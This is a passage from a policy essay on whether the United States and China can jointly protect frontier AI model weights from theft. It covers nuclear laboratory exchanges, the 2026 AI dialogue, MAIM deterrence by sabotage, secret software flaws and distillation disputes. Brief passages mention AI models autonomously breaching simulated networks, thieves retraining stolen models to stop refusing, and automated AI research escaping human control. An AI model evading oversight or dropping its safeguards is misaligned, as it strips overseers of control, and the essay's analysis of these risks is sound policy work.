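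An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and pointed out that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for safety. But by then, without proof that the exchanges themselves had leaked anything, American officials and members of Congress were discouraging contact, and the Chinese government broke off all relations with the Department of Energy's laboratories. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the allegations about Los Alamos.

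Pride then kept the American and Chinese weapons laboratories from resuming their cooperation. By 2004 the Chinese side was willing to resume if the United States stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and the Chinese general in charge would not drop the condition. The Cox report had embarrassed Chinese weapons scientists too, because it led the Chinese public to believe that the scientists' achievements were stolen.

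Civilian cooperation did recover. American laboratories held another demonstration at the Beijing institute in 2005, and before the 2008 Olympics they helped improve protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2011 the two governments agreed to set up a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes that better practices spread from the civilian institute to the weapons sites, but he admits that the Americans could no longer check this themselves.

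Even this channel has since narrowed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). In July 2026, NTI brought American and Chinese experts together at the same training centre for an unofficial dialogue.

Critics of the exchanges can also find support in Hecker's account. He thinks Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories did research, because that knowledge doesn't go out of date. The Chinese weapons laboratory later rebuilt itself largely on the American model. Most of what it learned came through universities, open publications and scientists returning from abroad, so the security programme can't have contributed much. Still, a joint project on weight security would also bring engineers from rival laboratories together, and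 some of them would learn more than the agenda allowed.

The exchanges suggest keeping joint work well away from anything secret. The two countries held their demonstration at a civilian institute, and cooperation later revived at civilian sites. Engineers could demonstrate protections for weights on a model that its developer has already published, so a visitor who stole the file would gain nothing.

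### Why weights are harder to guard together than nuclear material

A country can detect missing nuclear material by weighing its stock and checking the result against its records, and border guards with radiation detectors may be able to find what was taken. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so there is no shortage to detect, and nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy. Two states could check which protections each had installed, but a successful inspection would not show that nobody had already copied the weights.

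A stolen copy of a model's weights is also more useful than stolen plutonium, which a terrorist group would still have to make into a bomb. Zheng argues that the lessons of nuclear non-proliferation can't simply be applied to AI, because AI is cheap to obtain, easy to replicate and already in wide commercial use. This is true of AI in general but less so of closed frontier models, which a few companies hold in a few places. The nuclear comparison still holds for those models in this respect, at least until the weights first leak.

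The most serious problem with the comparison is that the rival's spies want different things in the two cases. The United States and China already had plenty of nuclear material and no reason to steal each other's. Their spies wanted designs, so the laboratories could help each other guard the material without making the designs harder to steal. With AI, terrorists and the rival's spies both want the model weights. The laboratory exchanges show that rivals can cooperate on security while they spy on each other, but not that they will cooperate on securing what they are trying to steal.

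### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two countries held their first governmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it produced nothing substantive, according to Zheng. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls this largely symbolic but still a sign that agreement is possible.

In May 2026, the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably wonder whether the Americans were coming to cooperate or to collect intelligence.

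In September, Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi Jinping then visited Washington. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the visit, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted as the summit closed that the presidents had reached no formal agreement on AI.

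The statements that followed, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), went a little further. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, or "super intelligence", as the Trump administration calls it, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese State Council said it would take place in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the working-level contacts might make relations more stable.

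On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue would include how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the talks took place before the end of November.

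The sentences in which the two governments announced the dialogue and the channel do not mention weights or theft, and neither of the topics Bessent named is weight security. But an assessment before release could cover how well the developer guards the model, and the governments could use a channel for serious incidents to report a theft. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident and on what information to share with whom. Washington and Beijing could include the theft of frontier weights by outsiders in such a definition. That would be a much smaller step than a common security standard, and neither side would have to open a data centre to the other.

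Even warning a rival of a theft would be awkward. Suppose an American developer found that somebody had copied its weights. If the thief was a criminal gang, a quick warning would give Chinese banks and hospitals time to prepare. But in the first few days, Washington might not know whether a gang or Chinese intelligence was responsible, and it would have to decide whether to warn the government it suspected.

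## The case for guarding against criminals while tolerating state spying

Two rival governments could agree to keep frontier weights away from criminals and terrorists without agreeing to stop spying on each other. Neither would have to call off an intelligence operation or admit foreign inspectors to a data centre. The best-known argument for this approach is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

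The three expect capable AI to make it much easier for small groups to attack computer networks or engineer a virus. A government can threaten another government with retaliation, but retaliation is little threat to a suicidal terrorist, so the government has to keep terrorists from getting the weights. The three want developers to guard against terrorists and against their own employees. They don't ask developers to keep out a rival superpower, and one of their headings reads "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible".

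Good evidence supports this case, at least for now. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, the security level meant to withstand a leading state's best effort, was not yet possible. Attempting it would also be expensive, because a developer would have to isolate its networks and vet its staff much as an intelligence agency does. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argue that closing all the gaps soon would take a lot of time and effort and badly hurt a developer's competitiveness. A company racing its competitors therefore has good reason not to try. A government that paid for the work over several years might do better.

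### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors also give a strategic reason for leaving a rival some access. They think that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by defeating their nuclear forces. No major power could safely let a rival be the only one with a superintelligence, so each would try to wreck the other's project first. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

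MAD deters a state from attacking by threatening retaliation, while MAIM deters it from pursuing a project that its rival would disable before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because a state that expects to lose its project has reason to hesitate.

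A state that wanted to stop a dangerous project would begin with espionage. Its hackers or agents might then quietly corrupt the training so that the model turned out worse than its makers expected. After that, the state could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that a rival takes a small act of sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

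They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They believe this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. It could also leave humans unable to control the result, which would endanger the country that started it as well as its rivals.

MAIM works only if each state can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. If a state moved its project to underground data centres on isolated networks, its rival would no longer know how close the project was to success and could no longer sabotage it quietly. The rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and using force. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its project while refusing demands for transparency and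 negotiation, they would take this as confirmation of hostile intent.

They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If they are right, even the victim benefits somewhat from the possibility of theft, because it gives a desperate rival an alternative to war.

### Objections and replies

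Some critics doubt that MAIM would deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues point out that a state that stops its project for fear of sabotage loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and if its rivals threatened only the most dangerous methods, it would have a reason to choose safer ones. This reply is sensible, but it defends the weaker claim that sabotage can slow and steer a project, not that it can prevent one.

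Two further objections concern the speed of AI progress. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, and question whether either country could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into a huge one. David Abecassis fears instead that automated research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years. Both answers can be right only if automated research is fast enough to leave rivals far behind but slow enough for them to notice and intervene. MAIM would matter much less outside that range.

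Jason Ross Arnold raises a more practical difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a new training method may not show up in those counts. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said it surprised them, even though the United States had watched Chinese AI for years. A state might miss such an advance and act too late, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause. Each side would also have reason to hide its progress or lie about it.

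Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is only partly convincing, because a mistake does more damage when a government has prepared to act on what it sees. Their better answer is that MAIM includes measures to improve the information, such as talks about which activities would provoke sabotage and, eventually, inspections.

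*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that states following MAIM would not settle into an equilibrium, and that MAIM's uncertainties would encourage miscalculation. Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to other critics who want precise red lines, point out that deterrence often works without them. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But governments had decades to learn how their rivals thought about nuclear weapons, and they may have only a few years to learn how their rivals think about AI.

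### What sabotage needs and what theft needs

Someone can accept MAIM without accepting weight theft. The scheme requires a state to observe its rival's project and be able to disrupt it, and the state can do both without a copy of the weights. A rival could read staff messages to learn that a developer had begun to automate its research, and could stop the work by cutting off the power.

Some protections for weights would therefore barely affect MAIM. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store, for example, doesn't hide the data centre or defend its cooling system. Hendrycks and Khoja note that large data centres give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A developer could protect its weights quite well and still be vulnerable to an attack on its data centre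 or a cut in its chip supply.

Other protections would interfere with state spying and sabotage. A completely isolated network keeps out thieves, but it also keeps out hackers who want to watch or corrupt the training. Strict staff vetting blocks agents sent for either purpose. As a state lost these covert options, it would have to rely more on force, the danger that *The Manhattan Trap* describes. Supporters of MAIM therefore have reason to be wary of the strictest isolation, but hardly any reason to oppose limits on copying.

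The victim would find it hard to permit one kind of spying and forbid the other. Arnold describes a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get ahead. An intruder who can read a developer's internal messages may soon find a password that gives access to the weights. A developer that discovers the intruder can't tell what the intruder was after, and will want to remove them either way.

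Mutual tolerance would also favour China, if Arnold is right about how hard each country's laboratories are to penetrate. He thinks American developers remain surprisingly lax about security, while Chinese ones benefit from close ties to a state that faces few restrictions on watching its citizens. He adds that the United States can learn a good deal from the models Chinese companies publish. But American officials who looked only at closed models might see tolerance as a concession.

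### Stopping criminals costs less than stopping states

The simplest argument for treating the two threats separately is that stopping criminals takes much less security than stopping states. On RAND's scale, SL5 must withstand operations with a thousand times the budget of those SL3 is meant to stop. Both governments could require their developers to meet SL3 without giving up much spying.

But SL3 might not stop North Korea, and a commitment to protect weights "from terrorists and criminals" might not cover North Korea at all, since it is a state. Keeping out other governments would require SL4, which would hinder the two rivals' routine spying on each other but still allow their highest-priority operations. SL4 might therefore suit two governments that were willing to give up easier theft but wanted to keep the option of spying on a few vital projects.

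Defences against theft by employees also block some foreign spies. If a developer lets staff work with weights only through software that hinders copying, the software hinders both an employee who wants to sell the model to a gang and one who reports to a foreign intelligence officer. The developer may never learn which it has stopped. Hendrycks and his co-authors can accept this, because they only doubt that trying to stop all spying is worthwhile and don't ask anyone to make it easier.

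Developers can aim their defences at criminals. It is less clear whether they can keep criminals out while tolerating state spying, because spying can help criminals. Weights stolen by a state may leak again, and software flaws that spies keep secret leave everyone who uses that software exposed.

### How a stolen copy can leak again

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that security researchers traced to the NSA, the American electronic spying agency. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got them. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, a program that broke into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

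Two governments soon reused EternalBlue. In May 2017, a program named WannaCry used it to spread across more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry locked users out of their files and demanded payment, and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue, among other methods, in NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies worldwide. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

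The NSA was probably among the best-defended organisations in the world, and it still lost control of some of its most valuable tools. The CIA also lost a large collection of hacking tools, which a former employee took and WikiLeaks published in 2017. According to an internal CIA review, the agency might never have noticed the loss if the thief had quietly given the collection to a foreign state. An intelligence service that stole a rival's model could likewise lose its copy without finding out.

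Stolen weights are less likely to leak a second time than stolen hacking tools. EternalBlue was a small program that the NSA had to send to other people's computers, where a victim might capture it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used a version of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, and suggested that the group had reconstructed them from an attack it had observed. A stolen model can stay in a single data centre, and its size makes it hard for an insider to smuggle out.

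But the damage from leaked weights would last longer, because no developer can issue a patch that disables a leaked model. Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company, and a month before the Shadow Brokers released the exploit. WannaCry spread among computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

The risk also depends on what the foreign intelligence service does with its stolen copy. Suppose, for illustration, that the original developer has a 4% chance each year of leaking the weights to criminals, and that the service guards its copy well enough to have a 1% chance. The combined chance is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or about 5%. If the service also passes the model to three companies in its own country, each of which guards it about as well as the original developer, the combined chance rises to 1 − 0.96⁴ × 0.99, or about 16%.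 A service that only wants to study the model can keep it in one place, but a government that wants it to help industry has to give many more people access.

A spy service has its own reasons to guard what it steals, as Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply, but the victim cannot inspect the stolen copy or insist on better protection. If criminals obtained the model, investigators would struggle to tell which copy had leaked.

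### Flaws that intelligence services keep secret

Intelligence services break into computers partly through zero-days, flaws in software or hardware that the maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. A service that finds one can report it to the maker, who will repair it for everybody, or keep it secret to use in an operation. If the service keeps it secret, everyone who uses the product remains exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

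American and Chinese developers use many of the same products. Both run their data centres largely on the Linux operating system, and both have relied on chips from the American company Nvidia. A flaw that would let the NSA into a laboratory in Hangzhou might let a criminal gang into one in San Francisco. The gang could find the flaw on its own, without stealing anything from the NSA.

The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and published its rules in 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, which normally have five working days to say whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation. If they can't reach a consensus, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies votes. The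 board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it is for spying or law enforcement. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

Outsiders can't tell how well this works. The office that oversees the American intelligence agencies reported that they disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, but it did not say how many they kept. The rules also exempt some flaws that agencies obtain under confidentiality agreements. Officials weigh American interests in the process, so they will tend to treat a flaw in a Chinese laboratory's defences as an opportunity for American spies, even though a criminal group could use the same flaw to steal a model and harm Americans with it.

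Since September 2021 China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the industry ministry shared these reports with organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Chinese intelligence may therefore learn of some flaws before most users can fix them.

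The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends on how often others find the same one, and estimates of that rate vary widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), examined just over 200 flaws that a private group had found and learned to exploit, and estimated that about 5.7% became public within a year because someone else found them. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

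The gap matters a great deal for an agency that wants to keep a flaw for as long as the NSA kept EternalBlue. If others found 5.7% of secret flaws each year, the chance that they would find a given flaw within five years would be about 25%. At 15% a year it would be 56%, and at 20% it would be 67%.

Neither estimate measures exactly what a government needs to know. Ablon and Bogart could count a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, so they missed cases in which another spy service found it and also kept it secret. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws reported to software makers, often for a reward, and some of these were probably easier to find than the flaws that intelligence services value most. The true rate for valuable flaws in 2017 may well have been between the two estimates.

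### How AI changes both problems

Both studies describe a time when people did most of the searching for software flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 prominent organisations was 142% above its 2025 level that April and 262% above it in May.

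Epoch AI, a research group, found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so some of the increase in flaws found may simply reflect more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

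An agency's secret software flaws are more likely to come to light whether AI models have improved or people are simply using them more. Developers of the Linux kernel repaired more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, according to figures attributed to the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). If AI raised the rate of rediscovery to 50% a year, a flaw would have only about a 3% chance of staying secret for five years.

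Faster rediscovery makes a secret flaw less valuable and more dangerous to keep, so the agencies in the American process should vote to disclose more often. But it could also do harm, because an intelligence service that expects to lose a way into a rival's laboratory within weeks has a reason to use it at once and copy whatever it can reach.

AI also reduces the skill an attacker needs, which weakens the case for treating gangs and states as separate problems. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. They succeeded in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small,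 weakly defended network until April of that year.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. RAND's lowest class of attacker is an amateur with several days and a budget of up to $1,000. The comparison is rough, because the model attacked a simulated company rather than a weight store, and RAND's figures cover a whole operation. Even so, one person with a good enough model may soon be able to carry out an attack that recently took an experienced team.

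Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test favored the attacker. No security team was watching the network, the network was smaller than most companies' networks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The best human attackers also still seem to have an advantage. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attempts to find unknown flaws in real systems, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the most difficult ones.

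Criminals' actual use of AI is less advanced so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, which it attributes largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. But Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. A developer at a solid SL3 should already have fixed most of them.

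States will also use better AI, and they will probably stay ahead of criminal gangs because they can afford far more computing power. Stopping criminals should therefore remain cheaper than stopping a superpower. But it will cost more than it did when RAND drew up its scale in 2024, because a gang with a capable model can attempt attacks that once required a state. Developers may need some SL4 measures just to keep gangs out, and the two governments would lose some of the easy access that tolerating state spying was supposed to preserve.

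The institute ran its test without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to stop the public from using its models for hacking, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do. They better indicate what a thief could do, because someone running a stolen copy can skip the developer's filters and train the model to stop refusing requests. If a spy service stole such a model and then lost it, as the NSA lost EternalBlue, the gangs that obtained it could use it to break into another developer.

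## The case for relying on national defences alone

Some American writers on AI security put little faith in agreements and would rely on defences instead. They think the rival state is both the most likely thief of a frontier model and the one that could do most with it. Unlike a pledge of restraint, defences don't depend on the rival's good faith. If American developers can keep Chinese intelligence out, the United States doesn't need a Chinese promise. If they can't, the United States will struggle to enforce the promise, because the victim may never discover the theft. A pledge might even do harm by persuading companies that they could spend less on security. Defences that could stop a superpower would also stop criminals and terrorists, so a country would need only one policy for all of them.

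### An early statement of the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out much of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to surpass people within several years and then to decide military competition between states. A country could spend trillions of dollars on such a system and lose its advantage if a rival copied one file.

Aschenbrenner didn't think a thief would gain much from the weights of 2024 models. He most feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. China could use a stolen copy to automate its own research at once, even if it had been far behind. He thought the United States would have time to make superintelligence safe if it led by one or two years, but that a lead of one or two months would push both countries to skip precautions. A theft would therefore endanger the United States even if it still won the race.

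He thought protecting training methods was more urgent than protecting weights. He estimated that American developers' unpublished methods could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power, and predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the public evidence doesn't show whether he was right. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but in April 2026 Lohn estimated that Chinese models were only about half a year behind. Leaks could explain the small gap, but so could published research, distillation and the skill of Chinese researchers.

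### Why the motive to steal is growing

Lohn's testimony to the congressional commission is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's essay. But Lohn points out that a foreign agency can study restricted models such as Mythos only by stealing them, and this will matter more as developers withhold more models. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals but gives rival states another reason to steal it.

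Lohn remembered the optimism in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met and it seemed that China might stop hacking for commercial gain, but hears less optimism now. In Lohn's account, China treats hacking as one of several ways to get American technology, along with recruiting experts, buying data and smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Chinese hacking of other American targets also continues. In August 2026 the NSA (2026) joined the FBI in warning about a China-linked group that targets military and critical infrastructure.

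The United States could adopt all of Lohn's remedies without China's consent. They include federal security rules for AI companies large enough to afford them, and more staff for the agencies that warn companies of threats. Lohn suggests that if Congress won't pass a law, CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, might be able to order developers to improve their security or at least report breaches. The Transportation Security Administration has already issued such orders for pipelines and railways.

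### What American agencies and companies allege

Most public evidence about Chinese acquisition of American models concerns distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation was the core of their model development. The companies allegedly got around bans on Chinese customers by using resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the user's identity.

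The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered it. Their account also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but those two came out in August and September 2025. The mistake is a reason to look for support elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the accusation is false.

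The American company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It later accused Alibaba in a letter to US senators, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a higher count for Alibaba over an overlapping period, so the two Alibaba figures can't be added together.

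| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba, first count | April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million |
| Alibaba, second count | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the accusation. But it explained how it identified them. For example, some account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts similar reports from OpenAI and Google. Together, these accounts make a fairly convincing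 case that large-scale distillation took place. It is less clear how much distillation helped. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said it had let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Just Security article favours sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain.

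### Why distillation is not weight theft

None of this shows that China has stolen any weights. Distillation leaves the weights on the developer's servers, so guarding them, however well, doesn't prevent it. A developer can look for suspicious accounts, and the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers suspected distillers receive to make them less useful. A developer could stop distillation altogether by withholding the model, but this would give foreign agencies the motive for theft that Lohn describes.

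Distillation gives some reason to distrust promises. If Anthropic is right, Chinese companies broke its terms of use on a huge scale and opened new accounts when it closed the old ones. But a company breaking a competitor's terms of use is different from a government breaking an agreement. Beijing's record on its own earlier pledges is a better guide to how it would treat a pledge about weights.

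As well as securing model weights, a government can punish those who get past the security. Just Security proposes sanctions in three stages against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The United States would first restrict exports to them, then stop American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and finally block their assets and dealings with Americans. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, which the United States would find hard to replace.

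The plan would ease the pressure if the companies met clear conditions, such as "verifiable commitments" to stop distilling. So even a punitive policy may eventually require a promise and a way to check it.

### China's reply

Chinese officials reject the accusations. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called them unfounded but had not read the specific reports. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) summarises the commerce ministry's fuller answer from the same day. The ministry called distillation "a neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It offered talks but threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington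 acted against Chinese companies.

People's Daily Online's *Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic* (2026) accused Washington of a double standard. It argued that Washington calls distillation an industry-wide practice when American companies do it and an attack when Chinese companies do. The commentary also accused American companies of using "overly broad geographic restrictions" to shut out Chinese competitors. It was published under a pen name that the Communist Party's newspaper uses for its views on foreign affairs.

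Some Chinese specialists see the distillation accusations as an attempt to hold China back. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said Washington habitually confuses commercial competition with national security (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

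In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao, a specialist in AI governance at Tsinghua University, points out that the law on distillation is ambiguous and that American companies have used similar methods among themselves. Xiao worries less about copying than about security arguments becoming "tools of exclusion", which would leave developing countries dependent on a few companies.

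The charge of double standards is partly fair. The American agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate technique, and Just Security acknowledges that American laboratories trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. But Chinese developers that publish their weights invite others to use them, while the American complaint is about fake accounts on a service closed to Chinese companies. Calling the restrictions too broad doesn't answer the allegation that Chinese companies evaded them by fraud.

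### The same case from Beijing

A Chinese official could argue just as well that the United States is the main thief. Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2014 that the NSA had broken into servers at the headquarters of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. China's Ministry of State Security made the same accusation in 2023 and said the operation had begun in 2009.

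Chinese authorities have since accused American intelligence of attacking research bodies as well. In 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said the NSA had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. In December 2024 China's cyber emergency response centre said it had dealt with two attacks by a suspected American intelligence agency, which had allegedly stolen trade secrets from an institute that designs advanced materials and from a large technology company. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long operation against the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time.

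The Huawei report is the best supported of these because it draws on the NSA's own documents. For the others, outsiders rely largely on the word of Chinese agencies, much as they rely on American agencies for what Beijing knows about distillation. None of the Chinese allegations concerns AI model weights.

China also protects its AI secrets in ways that American companies would find hard to copy. In 2023 it extended its counter-espionage law from state secrets and intelligence to any documents or data related to national security and interests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. Other news reports said DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

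Rival governments can each point to intrusions by the other and reasonably conclude that they should trust only their own defences. But if both act on that conclusion, each will take the other's growing secrecy as a sign that it is hiding something, and will spy more.

### Slower research and fewer recruits

The defences that Aschenbrenner thinks necessary would make an AI company resemble a nuclear weapons laboratory. Data centres would have no outside network connection and be as well guarded as the most secure military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and work in rooms built for handling secrets. Their employers would monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave for other jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran.

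Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow research, but argues that the United States would do better to work at 90% of its present speed and keep its lead than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. Like Anthropic, he thinks a company that slowed down alone might fall behind, so he wants all American developers to accept the 10% slowdown together.

The argument depends on the 10% figure, which is illustrative rather than measured. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, the average gap since 2023 according to Just Security, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. A 10% slowdown reduces a year's progress by 1.2 months. If only the lead matters, the added security is worthwhile when it lowers the year's chance of a theft by more than 17 percentage points, because 1.2 is about 17% of 7. If security slowed research by half, the United States would lose six months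 of progress, and the chance of a theft would have to fall by 86 points. The choice looks easy in Aschenbrenner's comparison because he assumes that thieves take everything without the extra security and nothing with it.

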